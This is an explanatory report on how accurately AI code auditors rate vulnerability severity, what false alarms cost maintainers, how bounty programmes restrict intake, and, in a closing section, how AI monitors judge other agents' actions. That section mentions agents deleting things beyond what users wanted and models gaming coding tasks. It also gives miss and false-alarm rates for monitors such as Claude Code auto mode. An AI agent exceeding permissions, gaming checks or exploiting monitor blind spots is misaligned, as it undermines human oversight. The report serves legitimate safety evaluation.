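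Still, the results give reason to doubt that more text will fix the problem. A full report adds facts, but its author also argues that the flaw is serious, and usually earns a larger reward for a more severe flaw. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to have one model rate the same flaws twice, once from the short description and once from the full report.

### Anthropic's ratings and the firms that check them

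By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings in open-source software as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and kept 1,094 (62.4%) at high or critical. Mythos had overrated the other 493 confirmed flaws, which were 28% of the findings checked. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that Mythos had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

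That is a large correction, but random errors alone could require one just as large. The unbiased auditor in the last section's example rated 260 flaws high or critical, and 80 of them (31%) were actually medium. The 493 overrated flaws are also 31% of the real flaws. The match is a coincidence because the example's numbers were invented, but the example shows that the May figures can't establish a bias.

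Mythos also rated 16,817 findings as medium or low. If a tenth of those were actually high severity, about 1,700 flaws would be underrated, roughly as many as the overrated ones expected among the 6,202.

In November, Anthropic published a table that includes every level. It compares Claude's first rating with the firm's for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
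|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of the findings. Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower, and its ratings were 0.08 levels too high on average. There is almost no inflation between medium and high, as Claude rated 1,430 findings high or above and the firms rated 1,411 that way. Most of the inflation is in the "critical" rating, which Claude used 302 times and the firms used 189 times.

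Claude gave 34 "low" ratings, while the firms gave 55. Random errors would have spread Claude's ratings towards both ends of the scale, producing too many "low" ratings as well, so this is better evidence of a real but small upward bias than the May figures are.

Claude also recognised 27 of the 55 findings that the firms rated low, while the older models recognised at most one in 25. But it rated 26 of the other 28 as high or critical. Errors that large probably come from missing facts rather than from weighing the same facts slightly differently. For example, a guard or a rule in the project's threat model could lower a finding from critical to low. Anthropic's table doesn't include the reasons, so this is a guess.

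The table probably overstates the accuracy of Claude's severity ratings. The firms left 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings in the table at one of those levels, compared with 69% for the real flaws in May. The increase may not reflect better models, because the table has only 57 findings that the firms downgraded below high, and there were already 493 in May. Unless the firms later raised some of those ratings, at least 436 of the downgraded findings are missing from the table.

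The likely reason is that the table covers only findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists what the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports high and critical findings first, so a finding that a firm lowers to medium may be reported later and stay out of the ledger. Some of the missing findings may also have been duplicates. The 88% therefore measures agreement only on findings that were selected partly by the firms' own ratings.

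Anthropic also doesn't say whether the firms see Claude's rating before choosing their own. If they do, they may sometimes agree because they are deferring to Claude.

### The larger gap with maintainers

Maintainers seem to disagree with Claude much more than the firms do. In September 2026, Garrity compared the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers must have rated at least 44% of Claude's high and critical findings below high.

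Garrity doesn't state how many findings this covers. According to Anthropic, a maintainer's rating typically comes from a published security advisory, and a finding has such a rating only if the maintainer provided it. At the time, the main ledger listed 82 CVEs and 77 GitHub advisories, so the comparison probably covers at most about 160 findings. With 160 findings, chance would move the maintainers' share by only about eight points either way, far less than the gap.

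The November table covers only the firms' ratings, so it can't confirm or refute the gap. The best newer evidence about maintainers, curl's batch from OSS Scanner, looks quite different. The scanner's ratings were usually too high by only one step at the bottom of the scale, with ordinary bugs rated as low-severity vulnerabilities.

Anthropic attributes the difference between Claude's ratings and the reviewers' to project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. It says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they take these rules into account. The missing rules are surely part of the answer, but if the firms were applying the maintainers' rules, their ratings should resemble the maintainers'. The firms rated 76% of the findings in the November table high or critical, almost the same share as Claude. The maintainers' 51% comes from a different group of findings,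 so the comparison is rough, but the firms appear closer to Claude than to the maintainers.

There are several ways to explain why maintainers rate lower.

Selection is one reason for the downgrades, since Claude had rated nearly all of the findings in Garrity's comparison high or critical, which left much more room to move down than up. A second selection effect works in the opposite direction, because maintainers seldom publish an advisory for something they consider an ordinary bug, so the comparison leaves out many of the findings they downgraded most. Nobody has published enough data to tell which effect is larger.

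The raters may also have used different scales, since Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude, the firms and the maintainers all used CVSS. Garrity (2026) points out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger contains the severity levels but none of the CVSS metrics behind them. Without those metrics, outsiders can't tell whether Claude overstated the harm, overlooked a login requirement or misunderstood the Scope metric.

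Maintainers could instead be underrating flaws to save themselves work, although they also know the software best. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity, with exceptions such as credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. That is a sensible way to decide whose rating counts, but it doesn't show that the maintainer is right.

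Data on real attacks can't settle whether AI severity ratings are too high. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. One was an SQL injection in the publishing platform Ghost, which Anthropic's dashboard lists as critical. Two cases are too few to calibrate the ratings. A low rate of exploitation also doesn't prove that the ratings were too high, because severity leaves out how likely an attack is, and maintainers can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

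### Incentives and deliberate caution

An AI auditor that inflates severity may be no worse than the people it replaces, since people who report flaws for money have a reason to exaggerate. None of these studies measures how much human reporters inflate severity, so it is unclear which of the two inflates it more.

The incentive does matter for interpreting the Huntr results, because reporters helped negotiate the reference scores. For the email-change flaw in the last section, the agreed Huntr score of 8.1 included the impact of an account takeover, which the reporter had never claimed. If many Huntr scores are inflated like this, the models overrated severity by even more than Feng and colleagues measured. But vendors have reasons to push scores down, so the two pressures may partly cancel out.

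The company that runs an AI model may benefit from large numbers of serious findings, even though the model doesn't collect a bounty. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws, using Claude's own ratings for those it had sent without review. Anthropic disclosed this, and its estimate of 3,900 corrected for Mythos's overrating. A reader who sees only the headline number may not know which kind of rating it is based on.

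Overrating can also be a deliberate policy. Suppose that treating a high-severity flaw as medium does a project nine times as much harm as treating a medium flaw as high. A rater then minimizes expected harm by calling a flaw high whenever there is more than a 10% chance that it is. Most of the flaws it calls high could turn out to be medium, even if all its probability estimates were correct.

GPT-4o's stated conservatism may be a crude version of this policy. But maintainers use ratings to decide what to fix first, and the models in the Huntr experiment lost that order by raising low-severity reports to the same level as serious ones. Adding one point to every score would have kept the order intact. An auditor can be cautious without losing the order by stating the most likely severity and, separately, how much worse the flaw might be.

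### Ways to correct the ratings

Garrity suspects that Claude received a generic prompt, and that instructions from an expert in severity would produce better ratings. The Huntr experiment offers modest support for this, since changing the prompt shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by only five points. But by design, the worked examples in those prompts did not state CVSS rules. A prompt that explains those rules, or includes the project's own rules, might help more.

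Feng and colleagues propose that the model choose the CVSS metrics and ordinary software calculate the score. In their experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama 3.1 model each chose values worth 10.0 but reported 9.8, which would be correct if Scope were Unchanged. Calculating the score outside the model removes such errors. It wouldn't do much to reduce inflated ratings, and in this case it would have raised the score. The greater benefit may be that reviewers can see the metrics. A maintainer can quickly correct a mistaken "no account needed", but has nothing specific to dispute in a bare "critical" rating.

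A more ambitious proposal separates what a reporter has shown from what the reporter claims. Feng and colleagues designed a form with fields for:

- the component at fault, and whose authority it runs under
- who controls the input, and what must be true before the attack works
- the ability that the attacker gains
- the effect that the test actually produced
- the further consequences that the reporter claims, which the model reads but doesn't score
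- the facts that nobody has established

They tried the form on four reports with two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus also had the CVSS specification and a tool for running code, and it calculated every score correctly. But it still mistook possible harm for achieved harm. Given the original email report, it reasoned that an attacker who could change the address could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. When it read the form instead, it scored the flaw 4.2.

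The result is encouraging, but the rating depends heavily on one sentence in the form. An earlier version stated explicitly that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, and with that wording the score was 2.4. Because of this sensitivity, the rating isn't very trustworthy, whichever number is right.

The form can also push scores too low. On a report about code injection, Opus's score fell from 9.8 to 7.8, although the published scores were 9.4 on Huntr and 9.8 at the NVD. Haiku scored the file-overwriting flaw at only 4.0 because the reporter's test had created a new file without showing that it could replace an existing one. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring what an attacker can do immediately after using the flaw, rather than the test's effect or the worst imaginable outcome. CVSS doesn't define that point, so raters would still have to agree on it. A reporter who wanted a larger bounty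 could also exaggerate in that field.

Raters can also leave a metric undetermined. For example, a library flaw might give an attacker full control without an account or the victim's help. With Scope Unchanged, it scores 9.8 if the attacker can reach it over a network and 8.4 if the attacker must already be on the machine. An honest rater who doesn't know which applies gives both scores and the fact that would decide between them. When the prompt allowed it, Haiku and Opus both marked the attacker's position and the required privileges as undetermined on all three reports about libraries.

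A model can also leave too many metrics undetermined. With the form, Haiku marked 26 of the 32 metrics across the four reports as undetermined, up from 10 without it. A maintainer who receives such a rating has to redo nearly all the work. Feng and colleagues recommend that a platform adopt an explicit policy for common gaps, such as how to treat library code. They also recommend sending a high or critical rating to a person when it depends on a chain of further attacks, a change of Scope or missing information.

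An AI auditor with access to the code can also look for the missing fact. For each metric, it could name what would lower the rating, such as a login check or a caller that accepts only local files, and then search for it. Program analysis can help with part of this. Feng and colleagues cite a method that determines whether an application can reach a vulnerable function in one of its libraries. Experiments in *Trusting the Tool* suggest that once models have a specific claim about a guard, they are fairly good at checking it. No published test has tried this approach on severity ratings, and searching the code couldn't reveal a firewall or any other protection that exists only where the software is installed.

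## What false alarms cost the people who read them

Somebody has to read every finding that an AI auditor reports, whether or not it is real, and this takes time. People who read many false alarms may also become slower to respond to the true ones or less careful with them, an effect called alarm fatigue. Most of the evidence for it comes from hospitals and psychology laboratories.

### Alarms in hospitals

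For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient set off 45% of the 12,671 alarms, so the overall rate depends heavily on that patient. The patient's heartbeat looked weak in six of the monitor's seven leads (electrical views of the heart) but clear in the seventh. The software could have avoided these false alarms by using all seven leads. An AI code auditor makes much the same mistake when it overlooks one row policy and then flags the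 300 invoice handlers that the policy protects.

Some true alarms didn't need treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening, so the staff couldn't ignore this kind of alarm.

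Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these no-action alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next potentially critical alarm.

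Alarm fatigue could explain that pattern, but a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also just be busy. The study was too small to adjust for workload, and Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge there was little evidence of alarm fatigue in hospitals when they began. A later study at the same hospital covered 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were critical. Nurses responded to the critical alarms in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017).

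More alarms can also have only a small effect on response times. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms in 11 seconds and milder ones in 132. The researchers estimated that going from 100 alarms an hour to 350 would add about two seconds for severe alarms and 52 for milder ones. Confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone helped the patient, but the staff seem to have kept up with severe alarms by letting the milder ones wait. People who read vulnerability reports can do the same only if they can trust the severity ratings.

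Evidence that alarm fatigue harms patients is weaker still. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. One death can show that the danger exists but not how common it is. In *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026) reviewed nine studies of alarm management in intensive care and found that they rarely measured what happened to patients. Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms, but the review couldn't show that doing so makes patients safer. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a literature review, reports that researchers haven't agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue.

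### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effects of false alarms from those of workload. *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, describes a series of experiments on how a false alarm affects a warning's credibility. They varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and one tested whether explaining a false alarm restores trust. In the basic design, participants faced an electric shock and received three successive warnings over three minutes. They could protect themselves at any point before the shock. Breznitz noticed that most people who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

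LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a less frightening task. Participants saw an overnight temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, then decided whether to salt a town's roads. False alarms had a significant but moderate effect on the 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Studies of real storm warnings have had mixed results.

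Missed events damage trust in a different way from false alarms. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) is a technical report that preceded a 2007 journal article. In its experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had an automatic aid that announced failures, and the researchers told them what kind of mistakes it would make. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure.

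| Aid | Share of its alarms that were true | Share of failures it announced | Average response to a failure when it sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no alarm) |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 20% | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose alarm often missed failures still trusted it when it sounded, but they didn't trust its silence, so they watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures it missed. Psychologists call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance". The misses reduced only reliance.

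False alarms reduced both. The students took longer to respond to true alarms than people with no aid at all, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings. Their tracking was worse than with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Other experiments have found that misses reduce compliance a little too, so the difference between the effects of false alarms and misses may not be absolute.

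More than half of that aid's alarms were true, which is better precision than many of the code scans described earlier achieved. The comparison is limited because each group had eight students, who made each decision in about a second. A maintainer may spend an afternoon on a report and can ask the reporter questions.

### Tolerance for false alarms in software

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, receive a constant stream of alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21. Participants confirmed that false alarms were very common, but the study recorded their impressions, so the 99% isn't a measured rate. In the interviews, most of the alarms that people called false were correct detections of legitimate behaviour. For instance, an administrator copying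 a large database can look like someone stealing data. Similarly, curl has received reports of real bugs that aren't security problems.

Developers give up on static analysers at much lower rates of error. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) says that customers of the analysis company Coverity tended to ignore its tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. Customers who had lost trust in the tool could also dismiss complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowered their trust further.

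Google set a stricter limit on false positives but defined them differently. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning that the developer does nothing about, even if it is correct. A mistaken warning that prompts a useful clean-up isn't counted. Google wanted fewer than 10% of the warnings shown during code review to be effective false positives. By this definition, the ordinary bugs that OSS Scanner reported to curl as vulnerabilities wouldn't be false positives if curl fixed them.

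These limits come from two companies' experience with warnings that are mostly about code quality. People should tolerate more false alarms when a true alarm is more valuable, and finding a remotely exploitable flaw is far more valuable than finding an unused variable.

### Intake restrictions in 2026

Several organisations decided in 2026 they could no longer read everything people sent them. curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February. In his slides from October, Stenberg describes the period before that as "signal to noise bankruptcy" and mentions the burnout from saying "This isn't real" many times a day.

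*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of submissions to curl's bounty programme in mid-2025 were low-quality AI output and about 5% were valid. The remaining 75% were invalid but were not low-quality AI output. A perfect filter for AI slop would therefore have raised the share of valid reports only from 5% to about 6%.

Fabricated reports can still take a disproportionate amount of time to review. Ding and colleagues point out that a clear, well-organised report used to be a sign of careful analysis. Language models write equally clear reports without that analysis, so a reviewer has to work through the argument to find where it fails.

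Closing the bounty was meant to remove the incentive for careless reports, and fabricated reports almost disappeared within months. But AI models improved over the same months, so the closure may not explain much of that drop. The total number of reports also didn't stay down.

On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme, which covers software that Google publishes, including the Go language and the Angular web framework. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google gave no counts and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then it directs researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source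 projects, which shifts some of the work from the people who read reports to the people who send them.

A case at Apple is less clear than the headlines suggest. According to Leong's (2026) summary of *Financial Times* reporting, *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, Apple limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once. Bynario, an Italian security startup, had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks. One could reportedly give an attacker full control of a Mac, and would be worth an estimated $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple's system blocked Bynario's attempt to report it.

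Apple's limit on submissions caused the delay by keeping the report from reaching Apple, so nobody there overlooked the flaw among bad reports. Poor reports contributed indirectly, because Apple had introduced the limit in response to them. Bynario's own volume may have contributed too. A researcher with 50 candidates and a limited number of submissions needs accurate severity ratings to know which candidates matter most.

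### Valid reports also take time

Maintainers spend time on a false report and normally gain nothing from it. A valid report often takes longer, because somebody has to understand the flaw, decide whether it is a vulnerability, fix it and tell users. Stenberg says that better reports take more time, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

Better precision won't necessarily reduce the workload much. Only four of the 45 findings in curl's November batch described no real problem. If each finding took four hours, the batch would take 180 hours, and removing those four would save 16, leaving the maintainers with 164 hours of work. Stenberg describes open-source projects in general as understaffed, underfunded and overworked.

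The two burdens need different remedies. Filters and better auditors reduce false reports. To handle valid ones, projects need more people, more money, or reports that include a correct patch. Rejecting valid reports shortens the queue but leaves the flaws unfixed.

### The $315 scan

Stenberg's slides also include an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells application security software. An AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high. Contrast estimated that reviewing the findings at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000.

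The sum implies 1,780 hours of work at about $72 an hour. Each finding cost 9 cents to produce and $36 to read, about 400 times as much. The sum is a vendor's illustration, and its assumptions deserve some scrutiny.

Half an hour per finding is reasonable for a first verdict, since Li and colleagues took more than 20 minutes per warning in their project-wide scans. A full assessment would take longer. At four hours per finding, reviewing all the findings would cost more than $1 million.

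The assumption that someone reads all 3,560 findings is harder to defend. A team could read only the 1,000 high-severity ones for $36,000, or read 50 chosen at random for $1,800 and abandon the scan if nearly all were false. Many findings may also have the same cause, as most of CodeQL's warnings about gpac did, and nobody would spend half an hour on each of those.

The scan also seems to have been very cheap for its size. Spending another $5 per finding to have an agent try to trigger the flaw would have cost the team $17,800. If that had eliminated half the findings, it would have saved $64,000 in reading costs.

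The example also leaves out how many of the findings were real, which readers need to know to judge whether reading them was worth the cost. If all of them were real, $36 per flaw would be a bargain, but if none were, the team would have wasted $128,000.

### When a report is worth reading

Reading a report pays when

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the report is valid, *V* is the value of fixing the flaw and *c* is the cost of reading. Suppose a fix is worth $400 and reading costs $36. The imaginary auditor in the first section had a precision of 8.3%, so each of its reports is worth $33 on average and isn't worth reading. When the same auditor had to trigger each flaw before reporting it, its precision rose to 78%. Each report is then worth $314, and reading it clearly pays.

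Dividing *c* by *p* gives the cost of reading for each real flaw, which is also the least that a fix must be worth.

| Time per report | Cost per real flaw at 8.3% precision | Cost per real flaw at 78% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes ($36) | $432 | $46 |
| Four hours ($288) | $3,456 | $367 |

The rule is simplified. Dismissing an obviously false report takes less time than confirming a real flaw, so *c* should be an average over both. The value of a fix is also hard to estimate, because it depends on whether an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. A team with a full queue also has to choose among reports, so it should start with those that offer the most value per hour.

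Reporters who apply the same rule to their own costs get a very different answer. If a finding costs 9 cents to produce and a valid one earns $1,000, submitting it pays whenever its chance of being valid is better than about one in 11,000. (This ignores the few minutes it takes to submit a report, but an agent can do that too.) Someone else has to read the reports, so a bounty can attract thousands that aren't worth reading.

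### Ten findings in a queue

Severity ratings affect which flaws get read first. Suppose an auditor reports ten real flaws, and a maintainer reads them from highest rating to lowest, taking equal ratings in order of arrival.

| Arrival | Correct severity | Auditor's rating | Place in queue with correct ratings | Place in queue with auditor's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium | Critical | 4 | 1 |
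| 2 | Low | High | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | High | Critical | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Medium | Critical | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | Low | Medium | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | High | Critical | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | Medium | High | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | Critical | Critical | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | Low | Low | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | Medium | High | 7 | 8 |

The auditor rates the worst flaw correctly, but the maintainer reads it fifth instead of first because four lesser flaws have the same rating. Those four take four hours each, so the maintainer reaches the worst flaw 16 hours, or two working days, later. This auditor inflates severity much more than Claude did in Anthropic's November table, and a milder bias would cause a shorter delay.

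If *k* findings share the top rating and are listed in random order, the worst of them will be in position (*k* + 1)/2 on average. With five findings, that is third. If a report has ten findings and the auditor rates them all critical, the average position is 5.5, and the ratings are useless for deciding what to read first.

Numerical scores can make the delay worse. If an auditor assumes the worst when information is missing, a vague report might score 9.8 while a well-documented critical flaw scores 9.1. A maintainer who sorts by score would read all the vague reports before the critical one.

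False alarms lengthen the wait further. At 8.3% precision, the ten real flaws would arrive with 110 false ones. If the auditor also rated half of the false ones critical and everything arrived in random order, an average of about 27 false alarms and two lesser flaws would come before the worst flaw. The maintainer would need about 22 hours to reach it, at half an hour per false alarm and four hours per real flaw.

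### The cost of a missed flaw

The same rule supports the view of people who worry more about missed flaws than about false alarms. Suppose a flaw would let attackers do $1 million of damage, and there is a 1% chance that they will exploit it if nobody fixes it now. Fixing it is then worth $10,000. At $36 per report, reading pays if even one report in 270 is valid. The 8.3% queue is well above that rate, and reading it would pay even at four hours per report.

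That 1% is invented, and the real figure depends on how often attackers and researchers find the same flaws. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites RAND research that found an overlap below 1% over 90 days but about 40% over 14 years. That research predates current AI models. Stenberg says curl receives many duplicate reports because several people now run the same tools on it. Attackers can run those tools too, so the value of fixing a flaw quickly has probably risen.

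This is a strong argument for reading a queue of mostly false alarms if the alternative is to ignore it. But a maintainer who works 40 hours a week can read only 80 reports at half an hour each. About seven of those will be real if precision is 8.3%, compared with about 63 if it is 78%. The more valuable it is to find the missed flaws, the more important it is that reporters filter out false alarms before a maintainer reads them.

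### Fees, limits and AI triage

Bounty platforms and the projects that use them have introduced many rules to reduce the number of poor reports. Oyama and colleagues list these among others:

| Rule | Who uses it | What it may cost a genuine reporter |
|---|---|---|
| A working demonstration of each flaw | GitHub | Flaws that are hard or risky to demonstrate |
| One report a day until the first paid one | Immunefi | Delay for a newcomer with several findings |
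| A deposit, which the platform keeps if a report is spam | Cantina | Money at risk, which some people can't easily pay |
| Stricter limits for people with poor records | Code4rena | Delay after a run of honest mistakes |
| No reports from newcomers without a record | Node.js | The chance to report at all through that channel |

A deposit makes reporters help pay for the time spent reading their reports. With a $1,000 bounty and a $50 deposit that the platform keeps after every rejection, submitting pays only if the report has at least a 4.8% chance of being valid. Someone who submits findings with a 1% chance of being valid would lose about $40 on each, on average. Cantina returns the deposit when a rejected report was made in good faith, which is fairer to honest reporters, but someone has to read the report closely enough to judge that. A deposit might drive volunteers away from a project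 that pays no bounty, because the project has less to offer them.

Reputation limits don't burden reporters with a good record. They work badly for newcomers, who may have a valuable first finding, and they don't help much if a trusted reporter starts sending unchecked AI output.

Requiring a demonstration can also exclude real flaws. Oyama and colleagues describe a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. The reviewers wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys, but getting it would have meant carrying out an attack. The reviewers closed the reports without paying.

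Oyama and colleagues also built a mathematical model of these rules. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws, and each researcher takes part only if the expected reward covers the trouble of reporting. Stricter rules add to that trouble for researchers but not for attackers, who never use the platform. Some researchers leave, and attackers win more of the races. The software company's costs are

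cost = damage from attacks + bounties paid + *β* × total search effort

where *β* stands for the burden of processing reports. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If processing is free (*β* = 0), the company's costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. If *β* is 0.4, they fall from 16.8 to 15.7. The rules start to pay when *β* is above about 0.21, and this threshold is higher for companies that would lose more in an attack.

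The model's numbers don't come from real data. All its reports come from people who are genuinely searching for flaws, so it leaves out the rules' main intended benefit, which is less spam. It is better evidence about their hidden drawback. The researchers who stay face fewer rivals and succeed more often, so people running a platform who look only at success per researcher could think the rules are working while fewer people search for flaws.

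The paper also offers a test that companies can apply to their own records. A rule has certainly helped if the money it saved exceeds the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the damage each flaw could do. Suppose a rule saves $50,000 a year in reading and bounties, while valid severe reports fall from ten to seven. If each unreported flaw could cause $10,000 of damage, the loss is at most $30,000 and the rule has helped. If each could cause $20,000, the possible loss is $60,000 and the test is inconclusive, because attackers may never find some of those flaws.

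An AI model that sorts incoming reports puts no extra burden on the people who send them, but its mistakes can discourage them. The model also needs more than the text of each report. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5 rejected 86% of the invalid reports when it was given similar past reports for comparison, but it also rejected about 12% of the valid ones.

If those rates held for the imaginary auditor's 1,080 findings, which they may not, people would have 218 left to read, 79 of them real. Precision would rise from 8.3% to 36%. The team would save about $31,000 at $36 per finding but miss 11 real flaws, so the filter would save money overall only if finding those flaws was worth less than about $2,800 each on average.

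The team could limit the loss by moving rejected findings to the back of the queue instead of deleting them, and by reading a random sample of them to see what the filter gets wrong. The sample would have to be fairly large. With 11 real flaws among 862 rejected findings, a 5% sample would probably contain none of them, and the team might wrongly conclude that the filter makes no mistakes.

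## False alarms when AI models monitor other AI systems

AI companies also use models to check what other models do. A monitor reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous, while a judge model scores the log of a finished run. Both can miss system-wide protections and overrate severity, just as code auditors do.

An agent working on the invoice application might run a command that deletes the invoice table. The database may be a disposable copy inside a sandbox, the agent's account may lack permission to delete anything, or the developer may have asked for the deletion an hour earlier. A monitor that reads only the command can't detect these circumstances, just as an auditor that reads only the handler can't detect the row policy. A judge model can also rate a possible harm as an actual one, for example by scoring the run as if invoices were lost when the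 database had rejected the command.

Companies have published several false-alarm rates for monitors. Evidence about severity is much thinner.

### Critics that invent bugs

Some of the earliest measurements come from models that check AI-written code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. Contractors then rated critiques of the code without knowing whether a person or a model had written each critique.

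CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. The system generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and scored each on its predicted quality, plus a bonus for every passage it criticised, to pick one. A larger bonus produced critiques that covered more real problems but also more nonexistent ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

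CriticGPT worked on short snippets and couldn't open other files. In a follow-up, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) let GPT-5 search the whole repository and run code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it read only the proposed change. This fits the explanation that missing context causes false alarms, although running the code may also have helped.

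Better tools didn't remove the trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms. OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some bugs so that developers would trust its comments. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of those comments. The other comments weren't necessarily wrong, since a developer may ignore a correct remark about a typo.

Models that monitor behaviour show a similar trade-off. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair were to the same task, but only one contained misbehaviour. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Asking the monitor to quote evidence reduced misses on safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms. Jin and Chen found a similar effect in code review when they asked for explanations and fixes.

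Training didn't produce a generally better monitor either. After training on insecure code, one small model missed none of the insecure code in the test and raised false alarms on only 3% of the safe code. But it missed 86% of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task. Most of the test consisted of single answers and pieces of code, so it is weaker evidence about long agent runs.

### Blocking an agent's actions

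Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a monitor in daily use. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a risky command. In auto mode, a model decides instead, in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully.

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting something without permission. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let more of the dangerous actions through.

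OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, in which a second agent reviews any action the first proposes to take outside its sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The second agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. Users may have carelessly approved some dangerous requests among the other 0.9%, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower.

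Both companies tested their own products. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises a less favourable result from a test of auto mode on deliberately vague requests, such as cleaning up branches without saying which ones.

| Monitor and test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
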